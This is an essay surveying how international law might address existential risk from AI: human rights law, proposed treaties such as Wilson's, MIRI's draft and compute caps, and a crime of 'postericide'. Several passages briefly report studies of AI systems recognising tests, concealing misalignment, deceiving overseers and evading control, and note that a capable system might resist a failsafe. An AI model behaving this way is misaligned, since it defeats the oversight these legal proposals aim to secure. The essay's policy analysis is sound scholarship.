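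No government has set up the convention, but others have proposed something like it. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) edited *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, a call for a comprehensive framework under international law. Globethics Foundation's *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026) describes a draft binding treaty, the "Munich Convention", to which more than 50 experts contributed.

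### An international AI bill of human rights

Shany, lead author on General comment No. 36, thinks that existing human rights law needs additions before it can deal with AI. *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) drew on consultations with human rights centres in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria.

Shany finds gaps in both AI instruments and human rights treaties. Recent AI instruments tend to be either very abstract, like the UN's Global Digital Compact, or very technical, like the EU's AI Act, which regulates products in detail without always making clear which right is at stake. Many are not binding, and the AI Act exempts national security. Human rights treaties have about the right level of detail, but they contain no general right to know how an algorithm reached a decision, or to have a human make it. They also bind states but not companies,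 and they rely on individual victims, who may never discover what an algorithm did to them.

The proposed bill would give people seven rights: access to AI systems, protection of their privacy, freedom from algorithmic bias, explanations of how systems work, protection from manipulation, the option of dealing with a human, and someone to hold accountable for harm. Shany would start with soft law because participants in the consultations thought a global treaty was unlikely and expected it to be weak if it did emerge. The model is the Universal Declaration, which led to the two Covenants. Those treaties entered into force only in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration, so this approach may be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within a few years.

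None of the seven rights in the bill mentions extinction or loss of control. The bill treats safety mainly as a quality that systems should have when people are given access to them. Shany's examples of "catastrophic mistakes" are operating on the wrong organ and giving away a person's assets. A regulator could apply two parts of the bill to these larger risks: the right to accountability, which calls for risk assessment and testing before launch, and the provision for restricting uses that pose unacceptable risks to society. But nothing in the bill would lead it to test whether a system could evade its makers' control. Shany later wrote in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights* that the aim is "certainly not to stop the advancements of AI".

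States would still have their duty under the right to life, but adopting this bill would add little to it where extinction is concerned.

### Present harms and extinction

Some human rights organisations go further and regard talk of extinction as a threat to their work. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, published in 2024 by the digital rights group Access Now, complains that organisations close to the effective altruism movement draw public attention to speculative risks while governments use AI for surveillance and other people use it to produce child abuse material. It also accuses these organisations of a utilitarian outlook at odds with human rights. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, by human rights advocates, argues that the debate leaves out the people AI already harms most, such as migrants and racial minorities. It adds that many who signed the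 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development were building the technology themselves.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint about attention in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't rule out competition for legislators' time or research money, which may be what campaigners notice.

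Access Now also dismissed the dangers as "science fiction risks that will never materialize", but later evidence has weakened that claim. By January 2026, Kolt and colleagues could cite studies of AI systems that enabled autonomous hacking, offered help with developing bioweapons, recognised when they were being tested and sometimes concealed their misalignment. These studies do not prove that extinction is likely, but a government could no longer reasonably call the underlying dangers imaginary.

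The charge of utilitarianism is stronger. Someone who cares only about the total number of future lives might accept grave abuses today to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly. Human rights law would forbid many of those abuses, which seems a reason to handle existential risk within that law, or at least subject to it.

Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that one framework can serve both camps, who could agree on practical measures while disagreeing about which danger matters most. For example, independent testing, public information about failures and liability for developers would help a person wrongly refused welfare and also help prevent a catastrophe. Access Now objects to the national security exemptions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and anyone worried about military AI escaping control should object to them too.

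A shared legal basis would not remove the competition for staff and money, however. An inspector who can find racial bias in a hiring algorithm probably cannot tell whether a model could help design a pathogen, so a regulator with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each kind of expert to employ.

### How widely governments accept human rights

Human rights treaties have very wide formal acceptance. More than 170 states have joined each of the two Covenants of 1966, and every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Few treaties on dangerous technologies began with comparable support.

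Many states, though, have joined human rights treaties with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change a treaty's effect on the state making them. When the United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the power to execute people for crimes committed as children, although the Covenant's article on the right to life forbids this. Several European governments objected, and the US Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005. When it ratified, the United States also declared that the Covenant's main provisions would not be enforceable in its courts without further legislation, so an American asking a judge to order the regulation of AI could not rely on the Covenant alone.

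The philosopher Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, overstates acceptance of the human rights framework by describing it as "ratified by all three jurisdictions", meaning China, the United States and the European Union. Of the two human rights covenants, China has ratified only the one on economic, social and cultural rights, and the United States only the one on civil and political rights. All three jurisdictions have ratified some treaties, including those against torture and racial discrimination, if one counts the EU's member states.

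Risse's main argument is better supported. For AI regulation to serve human rights, a government needs the practical power to enforce rules, control over the leading technology and a real commitment to rights. Risse thinks China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of these. China has the power and the technology, but it sets aside its privacy laws whenever the Communist Party's control is at stake, and its authorities have used AI to pick out Uyghurs for detention. The United States has the technology but little regulation. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few of the most advanced systems.

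This casts doubt on the expectation that authoritarian governments would welcome AI rules based on negative rights. China's government clearly wants some AI systems that violate rights, so long as it controls them. It may also want to prevent AI that nobody controls. A convention covering only loss of control might therefore attract China more easily than one that also protected privacy and liberty, but Bajgar and Horenovsky chose human rights partly because of their broad scope.

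Governments have disputed before whether human rights are universal. In the early 1990s the leaders of Singapore and Malaysia argued that "Asian values" put family, social order and economic development ahead of individual liberty. The Bangkok Declaration, which Asian governments adopted in 1993, accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to consider national and regional differences. The economist Amartya Sen replied that Asia's traditions are too varied to support the leaders' claim, and include old arguments for tolerance and freedom. The two sides mostly disagreed about free speech, elections and detention without trial. Singapore's foreign minister told a UN conference in 1993 that murder is murder wherever it happens, and that nobody claims torture as part of their cultural heritage. His statement supports the approach of Bajgar and Horenovsky, who want to begin with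 only the rights that protect people from such acts.

The public also seems broadly favourable to human rights. When the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 28 countries in 2018, 78% of respondents said it was important to have a law protecting human rights in their country. But 38% agreed that the only people who benefit from human rights are those who don't deserve them, such as criminals and terrorists. Online polls like this one also miss much of the population in poorer countries.

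### From a right to life to limits on a technology

Almost everyone accepts a right to life, but that does not mean they will accept the same limits on AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Bajgar and Horenovsky cite, observed that people often agree about a particular result while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Governments are in nearly the opposite position on AI, since they agree that people have a right to life but disagree about what it requires of an AI company.

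Some of the disagreement is about facts. A government that doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction can refuse to regulate it without rejecting anyone's right to life. Some of it is about who would bear the burden, because a limit on computing power would hurt the countries that lead in AI far more than the rest. Endorsing a right also doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma between rival countries.

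Even people who agree on the facts may apply the right differently. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in *Nature* in 2018, volunteers from 233 countries and territories made some 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Most preferred to save more lives, but the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but if people disagree about whom a car should save, they may well also disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines.

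According to Shany, negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention considered adding a detailed list of rights but dropped it because agreement did not seem politically feasible. This happened even though all the organisation's members had accepted the European Convention on Human Rights.

Governments may find it easier to agree on preventing extinction than on most issues, since none of them gains from extinction. Their existing agreement on the right to life gives negotiators a common vocabulary and makes open indifference to the risk embarrassing. They would still have to settle how dangerous AI is, who bears the burden of limiting it and how to verify compliance.

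### The living instrument

Human rights law has a well-established method for applying old texts to new conditions. Its best-known source is *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978). A court on the Isle of Man had sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting a pupil at his school. The European Court of Human Rights called the European Convention on Human Rights "a living instrument", to be interpreted in the light of present-day conditions, and held that the birching was a degrading punishment. It did so even though many governments had accepted corporal punishment when the Convention was drafted in 1950 and many islanders still supported it.

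The same method lets judges apply a right to life written in 1950 to a machine nobody had imagined then, without anyone having to amend the treaty. A country that had joined the treaty could not easily avoid the new interpretation.

But judges base these standards partly on what states already do. In *Tyrer* the Court said that it could not ignore commonly accepted standards of penal policy in the member states, most of which had given up judicial beating. Where states disagree, the Court usually gives each more discretion. A claim that the Convention now requires strict limits on AI would be hard to win until many European states had adopted such limits, and by then the claim would be less needed.

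The Court can reinterpret an old text only so far. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986) it refused to find a right to divorce in the Convention, because the drafters had deliberately left it out. Reinterpretation can also be slow, since the Court has to wait for someone to bring a suitable case. *Tyrer* came more than a quarter of a century after the Convention was signed.

Governments also resist broad readings of human rights. In May 2025 nine European leaders, including those of Italy and Denmark, published a letter asking whether the European Court of Human Rights had extended the European Convention too far in migration cases. Shany shares part of this concern, warning that judges and expert committees sometimes provoke a political backlash by overextending existing rights, and would prefer elected bodies to develop new ones. Also in May 2025, the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge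 in England and Wales, suggested considering whether and how to change the Convention to protect people in the machine age (Vos, 2025, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*).

### Vagueness, new rights and lawsuits

Human rights are too vague for a company to know from them whether it may train a large model, so Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that the law also needs more specific rules to be predictable. That makes their plan more practical, but also less different from ordinary regulation. Human rights would then be decisive only in cases that the specific rules missed, where developers would have the least warning of what the law required.

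Some also fear "rights inflation", in which each new right makes all the others count for less. *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022) started an online discussion in which one reader objected that if everything is a human rights issue, it becomes hard to concentrate on the most important ones. This is a fair objection to some proposals. Shany's list includes a right of access to AI, and Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss a right not to be lied to by machines. The objection has little force against a claim about extinction, which relies on the existing right to life. Just Security's contributors likewise think AI does not necessarily call for new rights.

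Another reader predicted that people would abuse a right not to be killed by AI by filing lawsuits to block development. The reader imagined residents delaying a British chip factory by at least five years because planners had not considered the existential risks of advanced chips. As evidence that such legal rights raise costs, the reader cited a study of American highways by the economist Leah Brooks and the legal scholar Zachary Liscow.

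Ramiro checked the study and found that it gave more weight to other causes. Rising incomes and house prices together accounted for almost all the increase in the cost of a mile of highway. But the data also fitted the explanation that, from the late 1960s, citizens gained new powers to challenge projects, for example through environmental reviews. The worry is therefore reasonable, although those powers came from planning and environmental statutes, not human rights treaties.

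How often such suits succeeded would depend on who could sue and what a judge could order. Ramiro doubts that judges would be bold enough to stop technology in general. They might stop something whose danger they could understand, such as research that makes viruses more transmissible, especially if similar work had already done harm.

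## The view that existential risk needs its own treaties

Supporters of separate treaties rarely dispute that people have a right to life, but they doubt that a body of law meant to protect individuals from governments can control technologies that endanger everyone. They point out that a human rights claim needs an identifiable person, a harm of some severity and a responsible state, while existential risk falls on everyone at once, may never materialise and often comes from private firms. They argue that states need treaties because reducing the risk takes technical limits, inspection and promises between rival governments, which courts cannot supply.

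### Where rights claims fall short

Liu, a legal scholar in Copenhagen, gives some support for the first of these premises in *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections*. Liu calls the human rights system "brittle", meaning that strain harms it disproportionately. Liu cites *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that ill-treatment must reach a minimum severity to breach the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. Liu also borrows a distinction between "injury", meaning harm that the law recognises, and "damage", meaning harm that it does not.

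A small increase in everyone's risk of death could easily count as damage in this sense. Suppose that training a new AI system creates a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction. The expected toll is more than 800,000 deaths, but each person's risk is slightly lower than the average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. A court would probably not consider that risk a severe harm to any one person.

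However, the premise is more accurate about human rights complaints than about states' duties. Under *Öneryıldız*, a case about an explosion at a rubbish tip, a government has to license and supervise dangerous activities before anyone knows who might die. It is not much of an obstacle either that private firms are involved, since states already have a duty to regulate them.

The premise about rival governments is much stronger. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) discusses why governments may systematically underinvest in preventing these disasters. A country that slows a dangerous technology bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born. The United States, for example, has only about 4% of the world's population.

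A government can use a treaty to make its own restraint depend on a rival's. For example, it could promise to limit its companies' AI training for as long as the rival did the same, and send inspectors to check. Human rights law deliberately rules out that kind of bargain. A state may not stop protecting its people because another state has stopped protecting its own. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others can usually suspend it, but they cannot suspend provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. That exception is sensible for torture, but it does not reassure a government that fears losing an arms race.

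The case against courts draws on the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one in 2008, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010. CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, also has legal immunities under its own treaties. Arvidsson still sees a role for outside reviewers, who would examine how reliable a risk assessment is without estimating the probability of disaster or deciding which scientists are right. They would ask whether the underlying theory is defective, whether the work contains mistakes, and whether the scientists were biased or neglected something. A court or an international agency could do this. Courts can therefore contribute more than the argument against them implies, although they still cannot write technical limits or carry out routine inspections.

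Liu wants to break the "monopoly" of human rights over harm and suffering so that there are more kinds of barrier against failure. The idea comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose "Swiss cheese" model of accidents places several imperfect barriers between a hazard and a loss. If two independent barriers each miss one danger in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. The gain is smaller if the barriers fail for the same reason, as a human rights court and a treaty might if both depended on the goodwill of the government that hosts the developer.

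This argument supports adding regimes. It does not support abandoning human rights, because removing a barrier would let more dangers through. "Monopoly" is also too strong a word for extinction risks, since several weapons treaties already deal with some of them.

### Wilson's treaty for three technologies

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson 2013) sets out the most complete plan for a single treaty, which would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, first looked for existing treaties that might serve this purpose and found none.

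The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is the closest existing treaty to one on existential risk from emerging technologies, but it covers genetically modified organisms and mostly applies when they cross borders. If a modified virus escapes from a laboratory, the state must notify the countries it may affect, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm. Each government also decides for itself which risks are acceptable, even though a single escape could harm every other country. A supplementary agreement on liability, which entered into force in 2018, mainly deals with damage after it has happened. The Biological Weapons Convention has a different gap because it permits research for peaceful purposes, including research that could cause a catastrophe by accident.

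Wilson's plan has eight parts and is more like a policy outline than a set of draft articles. The first part is a treaty that sets the same rules for every state and allows technologies to be added later. Wilson thought uniform rules were essential because researchers can move to countries with looser ones. Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to clone a human being, had threatened to go to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned human cloning.

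The second part is a binding form of the precautionary principle. If experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded an acceptable level, every state would have to regulate or prohibit the technology, and its developers could continue only if they rebutted the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability, the experts would identify the worst case, and states would have to take any modest-cost steps against it. Wilson's examples include a ban on synthesising certain highly fatal viruses until a vaccine has proved effective, and a requirement that any superintelligent AI that controls weapons have an approved failsafe.

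The third part, a body of experts, would make these decisions. It would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, such as issuing permits and bans, setting safety rules and imposing penalties. Its members would be scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society, and the member states could overrule the body by a majority or two-thirds vote.

The fourth part responds to the objection that citizens would lose access to a court. Wilson suggests either "science courts" in each country or an international court to which citizens could bring disputes, as Europeans can in Strasbourg. The judges would preferably be lawyers with scientific training, and for some activities the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable. Wilson considers ordinary American courts unsuitable because their rules on expert evidence favour testable theories that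 scientists generally accept, and nobody can test a prediction of human extinction.

A new treaty would also leave existing human rights treaties in force. A family bereaved by a laboratory leak could still make a claim under the right to life, with or without Wilson's court. Citizens would lose protection only if governments treated the new treaty as a replacement for their human rights duties.

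The experts would also have to consult the public before major decisions that were not urgent, and publish annual safety reports. Scientists would be trained, follow a code of conduct and have to report colleagues who broke it. Professional bodies like those that discipline lawyers would enforce the code. Dangerous laboratories would register internationally and open their records to inspectors, and each state would have to limit their number to what its regulators could oversee. Wilson also liked the biologist George Church's suggestion that governments license and track DNA synthesisers, the machines that print genetic material, and have them programmed to refuse dangerous sequences. A committee could require researchers to remove sensitive details from their papers. Wilson had in mind the scientists who in 2011 made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets.

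Much of this would still make sense for biology, because it specifies what governments should inspect and whom they should train. The plan is less detailed on AI, which Wilson regarded as a future danger. It calls for a failsafe but does not explain how engineers would keep a highly capable system from resisting it.

Wilson also asks governments to give up an unusual amount of control. An amendment drafted by the experts, including one adding a new technology, would bind every party once a simple or two-thirds majority approved it. Wilson cites the Montreal Protocol as the model, but its parties can use majority votes only to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Few major powers would let a majority of other countries decide which of their industries to restrict.

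### Joint development under an international authority

In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, the Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel (2016) also want international law to control AI but doubt that a ban would work. They write about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. They expect powerful states to refuse a ban because the economic advantages are too large. They also doubt that inspectors could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, since an engineer with a personal computer could work in secret.

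That last objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence. Companies now train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Someone with a personal computer can modify an existing model but cannot train a new one as capable as these.

Castel and Castel propose that all UN members develop superintelligence together instead of banning it. The law would treat it as the common heritage of mankind, which no country or company may appropriate, and an international authority would license the organisations that worked on it. The law of the sea already treats the deep seabed this way, but the United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

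They offer the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents for joint research. The first two are less encouraging than they seem, because China was not a partner in the space station and built its own, and the genome project ended up competing with a private company, Celera. Physicists cooperated well on the collider, but it offers little military or commercial advantage.

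The main attraction of a joint project is that it would weaken the incentive to race, but it would still aim to build superintelligence. Castel and Castel accept that confining such a system to an isolated computer would fail, so they rely on programming it with the right values. They would take these partly from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and partly from the Universal Declaration and the main human rights treaties, as the norms most likely to be acceptable everywhere. They therefore draw on human rights law for values that countries share, even though they argue for a separate regime. As with Bajgar and Horenovsky's plan, getting a very capable machine to keep to the values is harder than choosing them.

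### Treaty proposals for advanced AI

Most later proposals cover only AI. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes a ban on training any system with more than an agreed amount of computing power, or "compute". Limits on compute appeal to treaty writers because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a program might do.

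Other proposals show the range of options. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposed a conditional treaty that would let development continue under supervision. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, published a detailed draft agreement.

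The fifth is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement robustly. The organisers' examples of these prohibitions include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

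| Proposal | Trigger | Limits | Verification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI framework convention | Left mainly to protocols | Left mainly to protocols | Left mainly to protocols | Left mainly to protocols |
| Conditional treaty | Training above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and management | Network of government AI safety institutes | Order to pause development |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²² operations | Monitoring, then a ban above 10²⁴; ban on some research | Chip tracking and inspections | Trade measures, up to disabling a facility |
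| Chesterman's agency | AI that people cannot control or contain | Global red lines | International agency | Security Council, if it follows the nuclear model |
| Red lines call | Specified uses and behaviours | Prohibitions for states to negotiate | For states to negotiate | For states to negotiate |

Human rights play a small part in most of these plans. The red lines call lists systematic human rights violations among the dangers of AI, alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, relies on rights more heavily, using them to argue that general and superintelligent AI would be illegitimate. That argument could provide a legal reason for a ban, but governments would still need a treaty to define exactly what they were banning.

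MIRI's draft treaty is the most specific and drastic of these proposals. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as much compute as the draft would allow, so companies could no longer train models like it, though they could keep using existing systems. Supporters say the halt would last until development can proceed safely. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 similarly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it.

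Numerical limits go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about a sixty-fourth of that in four years, and a fixed limit would no longer stop it. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. Such a ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can do the research without a large building. It also restricts what scientists may investigate and discuss, so it conflicts with freedom of expression. The conditional treaty would avoid some of these problems by auditing what each model can do, but its auditors would have to know which abilities were dangerous and how to find them.

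Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, thinks calls for global bans are mostly futile. In a draft chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, Thierer wrote that no major power will "preemptively tie its hands" by agreeing not to develop offensive military AI. Thierer's published study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (R Street, 2023), instead recommends soft law, constant communication and agreements among small groups of countries.

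This is the most serious objection to an AI treaty. If the United States and China both stayed out, the treaty would not cover the most capable developers, and MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. But the objection also applies to human rights law, since a government unwilling to limit its companies by treaty is unlikely to do so because a UN committee asks. Refusal might also be temporary, since a treaty would bind both countries at once and neither would have to accept limits alone. An essay in Persuasion argues that governments could monitor and enforce an agreement on superintelligence. Enforcement would be easier because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and parties could refuse to sell to countries that stayed out.

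Enforcement against a great power would remain difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could expose a violation by either country but could not count on the Council to punish it. The effective penalty would be the other country resuming its own development. MIRI's draft goes further by allowing parties to disable a dangerous facility, but attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a catastrophic war.

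Negotiations can also take too long. States spent nine years negotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took another twelve to enter into force. But after years of preparation, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks of talks in 1963. A narrow agreement between a few willing governments can therefore be quick. For AI, this favours starting with a short list of prohibitions or a compute limit. A framework convention would be easier to sign, but states might not agree on its detailed duties until after developers had built the systems those duties were meant to prevent.

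### One treaty or several

Wilson preferred a single treaty partly because the technologies overlap. An AI system might design a pathogen, for instance, and the bodies running separate regimes could each assume that the other was responsible. A general treaty could also cover new dangers without a new negotiation, and would give the public one place to debate which risks to accept.

The United Nations would be the obvious home for a general treaty. Reinmar Nindler examined the UN's capability to manage existential risks, with a focus on AI, in a 2019 article in the *International Community Law Review*. The UN has seldom considered these risks together. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched its digital library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war. (This is Nick Wilson, not the Wilson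 who proposed the treaty.) Supporters can fairly say that nobody is responsible for the whole subject. But the same figures suggest that a general body might focus mostly on whichever danger governments already knew best.

Inspection is a good reason for separate treaties. A dangerous pathogen may fit in a small freezer, while a large AI training run needs a huge data centre, so they need different inspectors, equipment and lists of suspicious purchases. Membership is another reason, because an AI treaty could achieve a great deal with the few countries that make advanced chips or host the leading developers, but a pathogen treaty needs nearly every country with a competent laboratory. If one treaty covered both, a government that objected to the AI rules might also stay out of the pathogen rules.

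Wilson's choice of technologies shows how hard it is to predict which ones will matter most. In 2013 it seemed natural to treat nanotechnology as prominently as AI, and one of Wilson's examples was swarms of tiny robots searching for oil. AI has since become a far more pressing concern. A treaty with fixed rules for all three technologies would have become outdated, although a standing body of experts might have noticed the change earlier than governments did.

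Treaties organised by technology can also miss vulnerabilities that make any disaster worse, such as a food supply that depends on a few ports. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* maps the rules for such vulnerabilities as well as for hazards. Countries could assess these vulnerabilities jointly without putting every technology under the same legal limits. The best arrangement is probably one small scientific body that monitors all the risks, with separate treaties or protocols that each government can join one at a time.

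### A crime of endangering humanity

Treaties usually bind states, but they can also create crimes for which individuals go to prison. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes an international crime called "postericide", which a person would commit through intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

In McKinnon's sense, humanity is near extinction when a process is under way that would kill everyone if it continued. The guilty act is to start such a process or make it worse. McKinnon, a political theorist, chose near extinction rather than total extinction because criminal law deals with what happens to victims. Philosophers disagree about what makes total extinction bad, and some of their reasons, such as the loss of future knowledge, have little to do with crime. A dwindling population that had lost its food, health care and protection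 from violence would plainly be a victim.

A prosecutor could bring a charge of postericide before anyone had died. McKinnon compares the crime to drunk driving, which is illegal even when the driver gets home safely, because that type of conduct is known to be dangerous. International criminal law currently has no such crime of endangerment. States or large companies would usually carry out the conduct, but the court would try the individuals responsible.

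In one of McKinnon's two examples, a multinational company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while governments continue to burn fossil fuels. When a financial crash destroys the company decades later, the spraying stops abruptly and temperatures soar. In the other, a president ignores the scientific evidence on climate change and wrecks the main agreement to limit it.

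The proposal is linked to human rights, though less directly than a claim under the right to life. McKinnon bases it on human security, meaning people's reliable access to basic goods now and in the future. She hesitates to call this an individual right held against other individuals, because such a right might imply a duty to have children if most people freely chose to have none and humanity approached extinction. She prefers to treat security as a public good without which people cannot enjoy their rights. She then argues that because international criminal law should protect basic human rights, it should also protect the security they depend on. Her second justification, which does not rely on rights, is that international trials express humanity's condemnation of acts that destroy the conditions for living together.

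Postericide would be harder to apply to AI than to climate change. McKinnon adopts a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for when a danger is serious enough that its exact probability no longer matters. The possible loss must be massive, the cost of prevention must not be excessive, and people must understand how the disaster would happen and see the conditions for it building up. In 2017, she put AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory. Researchers have since learned more about how AI systems deceive their overseers and evade control, but they still disagree about whether this could lead to extinction.

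Proving recklessness might be easier. A reckless person is aware of an unjustified danger and goes ahead anyway. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause human extinction. They would argue that a more careless rival would otherwise develop it first, and a court would have to decide whether that justified the risk.

McKinnon acknowledges that a new crime could make international criminal law more fragile. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, so it would have difficulty reaching the people most likely to be accused. She also worries that powerful people would try hard to hide what they were doing. An AI executive who feared prosecution might stop commissioning risk assessments or warning the public, which would deprive regulators of the information that a treaty's inspectors need most.

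## The view that a separate treaty should rest on human rights and be limited by them

A treaty on existential risk would create powers over laboratories, companies and scientists. The experts in Wilson's proposal could ban research, for example, and MIRI's draft would restrict what scientists may study. A third group of proposals is also based on the view that states need new rules, but would use human rights both to justify the rules and to limit the powers they create.

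Vöneky laid the groundwork for this view in a 2018 chapter, which concludes that binding human rights are, and should be, among the pillars of a governance system with several layers. She limits the argument to risks from science and technology, because humans are fully responsible for what their inventions do.

### What human rights add to legitimacy

A rule can be called legitimate because people accept it or because they have good reason to accept it. Vöneky (also spelled Voeneky) and Neuman draw this distinction in *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, the 2018 book that contains the chapter. Vöneky uses the second sense. In her view, rules on existential risk are legitimate if they have a moral justification beyond states' agreement to them and fit existing international law so far as that law reflects moral values.

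Utilitarianism could also supply a moral justification. Vöneky (2020), in *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, rejects it as the main standard for regulating AI, though she doesn't try to refute it in general. One of her reasons is that nobody can quantify many of the risks and benefits of research. Another is that human rights already bind states and courts apply them.

Her own approach also needs estimates, which weakens the first reason. She thinks states must reduce existential risks in proportion to their probability and severity. A government would have to weigh the right to life against the freedom of research, which she derives from the freedoms of thought and expression, and to do that it would need some idea of how dangerous the research was. Her approach differs because human rights law forbids some acts, such as torture, whatever the risk estimates are.

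Human rights also affect who takes part in decisions. Vöneky argues that people should have a say in decisions about AI that affect them. She criticises the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, partly because some of the experts who helped draft them worked for AI companies or had close links to them. She proposes taking advice from three separate groups: experts with no financial ties to the industry, experts who work for it, and members of civil society. Governments could then compare their recommendations. Wilson's expert body could easily adopt this arrangement. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, find that debates about governing AI have largely neglected political legitimacy, so the question of who takes part deserves more attention.

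Vöneky recommends a soft-law declaration on AI ethics and human rights from the UN or UNESCO rather than a treaty. But her paper also contains a good reason to go further. In 2017 the United States told the UN Human Rights Committee that it did not accept a duty under the Covenant's right to life to protect people from private parties. The United States, which has the most leading AI companies, therefore rejects the positive obligation on which Druzin and colleagues rely. It could accept the same duty in a new treaty without conceding that the Covenant already imposes it.

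A separate treaty might also protect human rights law. Voeneky and Neuman describe the human rights system as overburdened. They fear that lawyers could make it irrelevant by failing to adapt it, or unworkable by stretching it too far. Limits on computing power and rules for laboratories would fit better in a separate treaty.

### How lawyers fit treaties together

International law has no parliament to keep its treaties consistent. States negotiate on trade, weapons, the environment and human rights in different places, often through different ministries. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, studied the resulting problems between 2002 and 2006. Its *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) contains 42 conclusions about how to handle overlapping rules.

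Lawyers should first try to read the treaty and human rights law as compatible. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties helps because it requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider other relevant international rules that bind its parties. If an AI treaty allowed "appropriate inspections", for instance, a court could use the right to privacy to decide which inspections were appropriate.

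A treaty on dangerous technologies would also help in interpreting human rights law. That law requires reasonable care to protect life, and the treaty would show what governments consider reasonable. A state that ignored agreed safety standards would find it hard to claim that it had taken care.

Article 31(3)(c) is less useful when the two treaties have different members. The Commission considers another treaty especially relevant if the same states have joined both, or if its rules have become customary law. China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so it could object if a court read the Covenant into an AI treaty. It would find it harder to object to customary rules, such as the ban on torture, or to rights set out in the AI treaty itself.

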